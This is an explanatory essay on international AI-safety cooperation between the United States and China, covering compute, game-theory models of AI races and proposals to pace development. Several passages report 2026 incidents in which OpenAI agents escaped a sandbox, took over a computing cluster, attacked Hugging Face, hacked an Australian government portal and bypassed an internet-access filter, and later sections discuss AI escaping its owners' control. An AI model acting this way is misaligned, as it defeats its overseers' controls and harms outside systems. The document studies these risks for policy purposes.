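# International cooperation on AI safety between competing states

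## Why rivalry between states makes AI safety an international problem

International cooperation on AI safety is governments' joint effort to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, including its use in attacks, accidents, and loss of human control. The governments of the United States and China matter most. Their companies do most of the work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and both governments expect it to bring economic and military advantages. Each has a reason to want careful development everywhere but fears that its own caution will let the other get ahead.

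### How frontier AI is made

An AI model consists of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, a computer program repeatedly adjusts the weights while it processes text and other data. Engineers write that program, but not the rules by which the finished model answers a question. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or give it a goal by editing the weights by hand. Much of the worry about controlling AI comes from these two limits.

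Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so most developers guard them closely. But developers have published the weights of some models, including DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gpt-oss-120B from the American company OpenAI.

Training and inference both use compute, the computing power that specialised AI chips supply in data centres. To train a more capable model, a developer can use more chips, run them for longer or improve the algorithm so that the same chips produce better results.

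Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Scher and colleagues give a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1. If all eight billion people on Earth did one multiplication every second, they would need some 16 million years to do that many. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick for computing power, would need about three months at half their peak speed.

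*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, says that frontier development requires thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and that by early 2025 the number was already nearing hundreds of thousands. Few organisations can pay for this, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The scale also gives governments something they can monitor, since a large data centre is much easier to find and count than an idea or software.

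### How one country's model can harm another

Misuse is the simplest way for harm from AI to cross borders. A person who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network can use a model made in another country, because companies sell access abroad and published or stolen weights can be run anywhere. A 2026 report by IFP, a policy institute in Washington, cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Good answers to written questions do not prove that an amateur could do the laboratory work, but if someone did, the resulting disease would not be confined to the country that trained the model.

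The other route does not require a malicious user. In July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. As IFP recounts, they took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks online by themselves) also hacked into an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). An American company's product had therefore intruded on an allied government. Anthropic and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

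These episodes show that harm can travel by this route, but experts disagree about how much. IFP calls the risks of faster, more automated AI development plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the danger extends to human extinction. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. An opinion survey is weak evidence about an unprecedented event, but it shows that the concern is not confined to a fringe.

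Some AI harms fall mainly on the country where they originate, such as when a company gains too much economic power or a police force uses AI to watch its own citizens. Domestic law can deal with much of this harm. The case for international action is strongest where a government cannot protect its people by regulating its own companies, however strictly.

### The cost of slowing alone

Precautions slow AI developers down. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release must wait for the results, and longer if it has to fix a problem. Engineers and chips used for monitoring cannot be used to build the next model. If progress speeds up, the same delay of a few months puts a developer further behind its rivals.

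Baker and colleagues explain why a state can gain little from requiring AI safety alone. Suppose that a certain kind of AI system, if built carelessly, makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. One state requires its developers to take care and its rival does not. The first state has weakened its own industry but faces much the same danger as before, because terrorists can still use the rival's system. Both states might prefer that both be careful, but each may refuse to limit itself unless it can trust the other to do the same.

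Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. IFP, which is far more wary of slowing AI down, asks that any near-term policy avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries. The two groups disagree about how large the danger is, but both see that caution can put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals don't share it.

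The argument assumes that the danger is serious and that a rival's caution would reduce it, and not all governments agree. President Trump said in September 2026 that he worried about ceding America's edge over China and that winning would itself help address the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Someone who believes this would see a lead as a safety measure and slowing down as dangerous, even if China slowed down too. Better inspection would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the nature of the risk rather than the other side's honesty.

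### Evidence that competition lowers caution

Baker and colleagues list lapses at leading AI companies. Some companies fell short of their commitments to invest in safety or reportedly made safety culture a lower priority. Others suppressed whistleblowers, published safety frameworks that lacked commitments, or rushed products to market. The list draws largely on press reports from 2023 and 2024. It is better evidence that these lapses happened than that competition caused them, since a company without rivals might also trim an expensive safety programme.

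Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the abilities of the company's models, explicitly links precautions to competition. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the February 2026 version removed this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

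Baker and colleagues describe both the US and Chinese governments retreating from stricter AI rules. Technology lobbyists warned the US Congress that tough rules would cost the country its lead over China in AI, and this argument seems to have stopped a push for regulation. In the following months, senior legislators of both parties opposed prominent safety proposals, and one warned of "ceding ground to China". The Chinese government also backed away from stricter proposals, amid a discussion in which some held that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Lobbyists for AI companies have their own reasons to resist regulation, and they may have cited China because the argument was effective rather than because it was their motive. The argument still matters because legislators found it persuasive.

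President Trump used the same reasoning in November 2026. When CBS asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said that the risks were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails, but that he did not want regulations that would put the country in "a deep second position", as The Indian Express reported in *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also said that China had no guardrails, as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, but this is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that China pursues its own AI governance, and Baker and colleagues say Beijing backed away from stricter rules, which implies that it had considered them. If leaders on either side underestimate the other's precautions, they will see less reason to keep their own.

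### Evidence of one-sided restraint

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two of the leading AI companies stopped some of their work, though no international agreement required them to. OpenAI acted first, after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) it uses to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), adds that it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

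OpenAI went further in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Soon afterwards, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

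These decisions refute the strongest version of the claim about competition, that a developer in a race can never risk stopping. Anthropic paused some of its training about six months after deleting its pledge to do so. But the companies held back only after failures had occurred or shown up in their own tests, and the August pauses lasted weeks. A company whose agents break into other people's systems faces angry customers and legal trouble, so it has selfish reasons to stop and fix the fault. Holding back for a year because of a danger that has not yet appeared and would fall mostly on strangers would be a harder test, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did that in 2026.

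People in the industry do not seem to expect one company or country to show that kind of restraint alone. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of "pacing" AI development, meaning deliberately slowing it so that safety work can keep up. Garekar reports that by September leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were backing a coordinated slowdown, and that Trump and his allies dismissed the fears behind it as overblown or self-serving. The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, since a coordinated slowdown could suit companies that are already ahead, but it does not explain why a company would shelve its own product.

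### What states could agree to do

Some forms of cooperation require more trust than others, and exchanging information requires the least. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese government portal instead of an Australian one, Chinese officials would have had to guess whether the US government had ordered the intrusion. A prompt message through an agreed channel could prevent a dangerous mistake without requiring either side to slow its research.

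Under common standards, states require their own developers to take similar precautions. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that every new frontier model must be tested for how much it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and can't be released at large scale until the developer has dealt with any unmanageable risk. IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities.

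Limits on development go further because they deny a state something it could otherwise have. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds that threshold. IFP's version of pacing is milder. Once automated AI research passed a danger threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest work to safety research or wider use of existing models.

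States can also set up joint institutions to make decisions or carry out checks for them. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body beneath it. Such an institution could administer standards or limits, so states can combine these forms of cooperation.

States can also reach an understanding without a formal mechanism to support it. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

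An agreement of that sort relies on each side's word, but a state that gives up a real advantage will usually want verification, a way to check that the other party is keeping to the rules. A household electricity meter does this on a small scale by showing the supplier how much power the house has used without anyone inspecting the rooms. Verification for AI would have to show a rival what a data centre had been doing without revealing the weights, algorithms and data inside it, all of which the rival would like to have. It would also have to cover hidden data centres as well as declared ones. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually manage this, though many of the tools do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined cheat.

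Better verification tools would also not ensure that the rules being verified reduce the risk. Inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a developer used less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, and the model could still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that reduce the risk as a separate, unsolved problem.

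## When states race and when restraint pays

Two rival governments deciding how much care to take with AI must each guess what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, models their situation with a few simple games, and what diplomats need to do depends on which game applies. If a state gains by racing no matter what its rival does, an agreement will fail unless it removes the gain from cheating. When both sides would rather hold back together, each mostly needs evidence that the other will hold back.

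### The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the security dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both betrayed each other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the game at RAND in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). A state in this position races either way, to get ahead of a careful rival or to keep up with a careless one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present this argument for racing, then reject it. People who accept the argument tend to dismiss treaties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to reach superintelligence first, called an international safety treaty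 "fanciful" in 2024, as quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026).

The stag hunt has a different structure. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare, which is worth less. Neither wants to leave if the other stays, but a hunter who suspects the other is about to leave should leave too. Writers on AI often call this game a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

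The political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma in 1978. Two states want only to be safe, but when one arms to protect itself, the other feels threatened and arms in response, and both end up less secure. Abraham and colleagues note that this happens most easily when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities. AI has this problem because a model that is good at finding holes in computer networks can help repair them or break in. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which is ahead.

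### A worked example

Whether AI competition resembles the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt depends on how dangerous the two states think racing is. Suppose each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. These numbers represent everything a government cares about, including wealth, security and influence.

The model can also include a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by 10 and occurs with probability *q* if one state races and *r* if both do. A state that races alone then gets 5 − 10*q* on average, and its cautious rival gets −10*q*, because its own caution doesn't protect it from an accident abroad. If both race, each gets 2 − 10*r*.

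| Chance of catastrophe if one races / both race | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 30% / 40% | 3 | 2 | −3 | −2 | Do what the rival does |
| 30% / 60% | 3 | 2 | −3 | −4 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

When the risks are lowest, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by showing restraint too. If its rival races, it gets 0 by racing and −1 by showing restraint. Both therefore race and get 0, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

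At 30 and 40 per cent they are in a stag hunt. A state no longer wants to race alone, since that brings 2 rather than 3, but it would still rather race than be the only one to hold back. There are two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither state can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one both hold back, and in the other both race. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

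When a second state joining the race raises the risk from 30 to 60 per cent, each state does best to hold back even if its rival races. Racing would still give it some advantage, but not enough to outweigh the extra danger.

A state has no reason to race alone once *q* exceeds 20 per cent, and no reason to join a race once its entry would raise the risk by more than 20 percentage points. A technology can meet the second condition but not the first. If the risk is 10 per cent when one state races and 40 per cent when both do, each state would want to race if the other held back and to hold back if the other raced. Each might therefore try to commit to racing first, to force the other to hold back.

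### How likely detection has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by breaking an agreement to hold back unless the other is likely enough to discover the cheating in time. Suppose the two states facing risks of 10 and 20 per cent make such an agreement. If one cheats and the other discovers it in time, the other races too and both get 0. If not, the cheater gets 4. With *d* as the probability of timely discovery, cheating yields 4(1 − *d*) on average, while keeping the agreement yields 3. Keeping the agreement is therefore better when *d* exceeds 1/4.

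The larger the prize, the better detection must be. If racing alone were worth 9 rather than 5, a successful cheat would get 8 after allowing for the 10 per cent risk. The condition would become 8(1 − *d*) < 3, so *d* would have to exceed 5/8. If racing alone were worth 21, *d* would have to exceed 17/20. States that expect the winner to dominate the world therefore need much better inspection than states that expect only higher software sales.

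The words "in time" matter as much as the probability. Inspectors who prove a violation after the cheating state has secured its advantage add nothing to *d*. A slow-moving technology makes timely detection easier because the injured side has longer to catch up.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose a state that keeps its word still faces a one-in-ten chance that its rival will wrongly accuse it and start racing. Keeping the agreement then brings 2.7 instead of 3, and *d* has to exceed roughly a third instead of a quarter. More sensitive inspections may catch more cheats, but they will do little for the agreement if they also lead to more false accusations. The example also treats the two states as equals and ignores every other country. Researchers have built models that relax some of these simplifications.

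### When danger outweighs the prize

Abraham and colleagues model a race between two countries to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. Each country chooses either to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and give less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

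A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*. This gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If it exceeds the shared danger, *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose first place (*A*) is worth 10, second place (*B*) is worth 2, and *x* is 25 per cent. Accelerating then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning an extra 8, which is worth 2. The countries race if they both put the shared danger below 2. If they both put it above 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, and mutual caution can last once they reach it.

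Their model never reaches the bottom row of the table above, where restraint is best whatever the rival does, because they assume that one accelerating country creates all the danger and a second adds none. They acknowledge that countries would behave differently if two racers were more dangerous than one. It therefore matters whether a second racer would add to the risk, for example by making the first one hurry, or whether the first would be just as dangerous alone.

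Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other later. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and steady development leaves the countries better off in the meantime than a long race would, the threat to race permanently after one violation can hold both to the baseline. As AGI comes to look imminent, this threat weakens because fewer rounds remain in which to punish anyone, and cheating becomes more attractive because the final prize counts for more. This would favour an early agreement.

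Root reaches a compatible result in a later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), using a series of games. Cooperation against proliferation becomes possible when Root adds accumulating shared dangers, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

### Leaders and laggards

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, one of which can be ahead. Each state either pauses, which carries no risk in their model, or races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They measure the harm from that catastrophe against the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. They also vary how much the winner gains over the loser and how certain the stronger side is to win.

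The model gives two cost thresholds when the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. Below a cost of about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other does not. Doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. If uncertainty stays low but the winner's advantage is reduced by 30 per cent, the first threshold also falls to about 0.8.

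A lead gives the two states different incentives. Suppose one state would win an even race 88 per cent of the time. The leader can pause because it would probably still come first. The laggard will join the pause only if it puts the harm from a catastrophe above about 3.6, more than twice the threshold for equals. Over part of the range below that, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The laggard therefore gives up more under a moratorium that freezes the leader's position, even though the text imposes the same duties on both.

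The exact figures deserve little weight. The paper is a preprint that has not passed peer review, and its 15 per cent risk is only loosely based on expert surveys. Its model also lets states only race or pause, not continue development at a slower, safer pace. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would narrow the conditions under which a pause is stable. The direction of the results is more useful, and it agrees with the simpler models that restraint becomes easier when losing is less disastrous and when cutting corners does less to help a state win.

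### A danger that no longer deters

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger may not stop a race once it is under way. In his model, each player expects that if they wait, the other will deploy AGI. A disaster would ruin both equally, whoever caused it, so the danger is the same whether a player goes first or second and doesn't affect the choice. Only going first offers a chance of winning, so each player deploys.

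Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players go ahead even though they expect to lose on average. The region grows with the size of the disaster. He predicts that smaller disasters will not serve as warnings, because they leave the prize intact. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed such incidents, but they do not show how a state would behave.

The worked example shows how this result fits with the other models, which it appears to contradict. If a state is sure that its rival will race, the only danger it can still affect is the difference between *r* and *q*. If a second racer adds no danger, that difference is zero, and making the catastrophe ten times worse will not change the state's choice. Tan examines states that have already lost hope of stopping each other, while Abraham and colleagues examine the earlier stage, when each state can still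 influence what the other does and agreement is much easier.

Tan suggests closing the suicide region by making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, or by sharing the winnings. In the worst case, nobody may be left to collect damages, though Tan argues that liability could still deter reckless deployment beforehand. Sharing works in the worked example. With risks of 10 and 20 per cent, suppose that a state which races alone must hand 1.2 of its 5 to its rival. Racing alone now brings 2.8 after the risk, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Restraining alone brings 0.2, which is more than the 0 from mutual racing. Restraint therefore becomes the best choice whatever the rival does, without any increase in the risk of catastrophe.

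The difficulty is that the winner would have to compensate the loser after winning, when the loser could no longer force it to. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a bargain that starts before either side has won. The laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries with it. Each side can stop cooperating if the other does, so the pact can enforce itself. But when the rewards of leadership are high, this works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

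### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

The founding model of this literature comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works properly with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster.

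Each team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
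|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity makes it safer. More surprisingly, information can also make the race more dangerous. If two hostile teams learn how capable they both are, that alone raises the chance of disaster from zero to 42 per cent.

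Close races are the reason. When everyone's capability is known, the leader sets its safety level at the gap between itself and the second team, divided by the enmity *e*. At full enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether a rival is close, so it can't respond to one. Total ignorance is always safest in this model, though when enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

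Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that a race is on balance less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Their model lets a slightly weaker state win sometimes, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins, however narrow the margin. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically.

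A state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into speed. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War. Physicists on the project worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they went ahead with the first test in 1945, after Germany had surrendered.

Inspection can still help despite these findings, because an inspector can report whether a state is keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how good its AI systems are. Information about compliance raises *d* and makes an agreement easier to keep, while information about capabilities can show two states that they are nearly level. The findings therefore give negotiators a reason to keep capability information out of compliance reports, in addition to every government's wish to protect its secrets.

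Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, look more closely at the state that is behind. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, and in each period they can wait or deploy. A state that deploys chooses between a more capable but riskier version of the technology and one it understands better. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile takes the riskier option only if it catches up. A capable laggard that dreads the leader's victory takes it even while behind, because it otherwise has no chance of winning. In that case, catching up reduces the danger to both states.

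A long lead may give a state time to work on safety if its rival is too far behind to gamble, but a shorter lead can push a frightened rival into gambling. Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the total danger, because states then deploy versions they would previously have thought too risky. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the danger.

### Does a race to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

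Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that supporters of racing make: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, a state should be afraid to start the race.

The first risk of racing is war. To have a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state must be able to stop it from retaliating. A rival that saw an AI system with that ability coming would have good reason to attack data centres or chip factories before it was ready. The racing state could avoid this danger if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then the rival would not be racing either. It could try to work in secret, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because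 it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Espionage would erase the lead if rivals could steal the model, and protecting the model from theft would give them more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI system it had built. A system able to defeat every army on Earth could also defeat its owner's army. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, since rivals could keep up with or interrupt anything slower, and fast progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Even a controllable system would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it, so an American project meant to save democracy from Chinese domination might end democracy in the United States.

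Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt in which the reward for cooperating is very large. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (The payoffs in their table match this description only if the second state's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they believe imperfect inspection would be enough.

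The reasoning about war is persuasive as far as it goes, but there is little evidence of how governments would behave. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but those players didn't face the consequences of a real war. The premise that the winner would gain a decisive advantage is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, states have less reason to race or to attack.

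A second difficulty is that a government can want to lead in AI without wanting to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that in 2024 the dominant aim in US politics was a general technological advantage over China, and their argument does not show that this aim is self-defeating. They also think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Their hopes therefore depend on a superintelligence project being distinguishable from ordinary AI development. That may be difficult, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell general-purpose models to the public.

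A state may race to build superintelligence even if it believes that doing so carries a serious risk of extinction. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. An agreement could change that decision by lowering the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent.

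### When governments disagree about the danger

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument depends on governments believing that the combined dangers outweigh the prize, and it is far from clear that governments do. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is only about the prize. His view that the risks are manageable would place the United States in the top row of the worked example, whatever the true risks are.

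One confident government can be enough to start a race. Suppose the first state believes the risks are 10 and 20 per cent, while the second believes they are 30 and 40. The first races regardless. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that its rival will race, so it races too and expects −2 instead of −3. It would stay out only if it believed its own entry would make matters much worse. The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* may therefore fail to prevent a race even if it completely persuades one government.

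Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried about AI. They point to the executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in 2023, the 28 countries that joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year, and the safety institutes that followed. They also cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's authors. Signing a declaration or opening a safety institute is also a very small sacrifice for a state compared with giving up a lead. This evidence shows that governments recognise the danger, but not that they think it outweighs the benefits of leading.

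It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could prompt China to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The belief that a rival is already racing can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would have raced anyway.

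Two governments can still race when both privately worry about the danger. One might put the risk at 30 per cent and the other at 40, while each assumes that the other's estimate is much lower. Each would then expect the other to race and so would race itself, though either would have held back if it had known the other's estimate. Abraham and colleagues therefore ask for common knowledge of the danger, which means that each government must see the risk, know that its rival sees it, and know that the rival knows this.

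## Proposals to limit or slow AI development by agreement

Even if two governments agreed about the danger, they would still have to decide what to restrict and for how long. Existing proposals differ widely on both. The mildest would only prepare ways to slow development, while the strictest would ban large training runs, possibly for decades.

### Preparing to slow down

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked only for the means to pace automated AI research, which is research carried out by AI systems. They named no speed limit and no event that would trigger one, so a government could agree to the request while committing only money and officials' time. IFP objects that the signatories did not justify their claims and that many different policies would satisfy the request.

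IFP's researchers tested three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to automating all AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. The evidence is best for the first claim. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23 per cent in a similar time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used a simple forecasting model to estimate that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. But Epoch AI, which tracks model capabilities independently, had found no recent speedup in overall progress by August 2026. AI systems may do most of the research without making it much faster, for instance because experiments still have to wait for chips.

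IFP's own version of pacing depends on danger thresholds, which experts would set after identifying which automated research could cause severe harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would draft guidelines in advance. The guidelines would cover how closely people must supervise automated research and how a company that crossed a threshold could shift its resources without ruining its business. No one would have to commit to them yet.

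China also has a role in the preparatory stage. Besides working on joint guidelines, the two governments could use the AI dialogue they agreed to in September 2026 to discuss which verification technologies to use and whether to audit each other or have a third party do it.

The best argument for this plan is that it has few drawbacks if the danger never arrives. Without a plan, a government may act rashly if the danger does arrive, and IFP particularly fears a broad ban on new data centres. Even at a controlled pace, research might improve AI much faster than it does today.

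Scher and colleagues think waiting for a threshold is a mistake, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control who runs it, which requires far more intrusive inspection than controlling training. IFP proposes starting the slow work now, since verification tools could take years to build. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve might still accept the same threshold, because sceptics of rapid progress expect nobody to reach it. That is a sensible basis for compromise, but IFP does not answer its own question of how long policymakers would have to act if progress stayed exponential.

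### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slowing AI development now. One of his two reasons is that he believes AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer because models increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI's August finding does not support this, though Amodei can also see what Anthropic has not released.

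Amodei's other reason is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
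- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products.
- The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as they can verify it.

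Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Companies that took all three steps would give up some secrecy and speed, but Amodei says they would not have to stop training models. He hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

He opposed slowing down in 2023, because he thought researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compares studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

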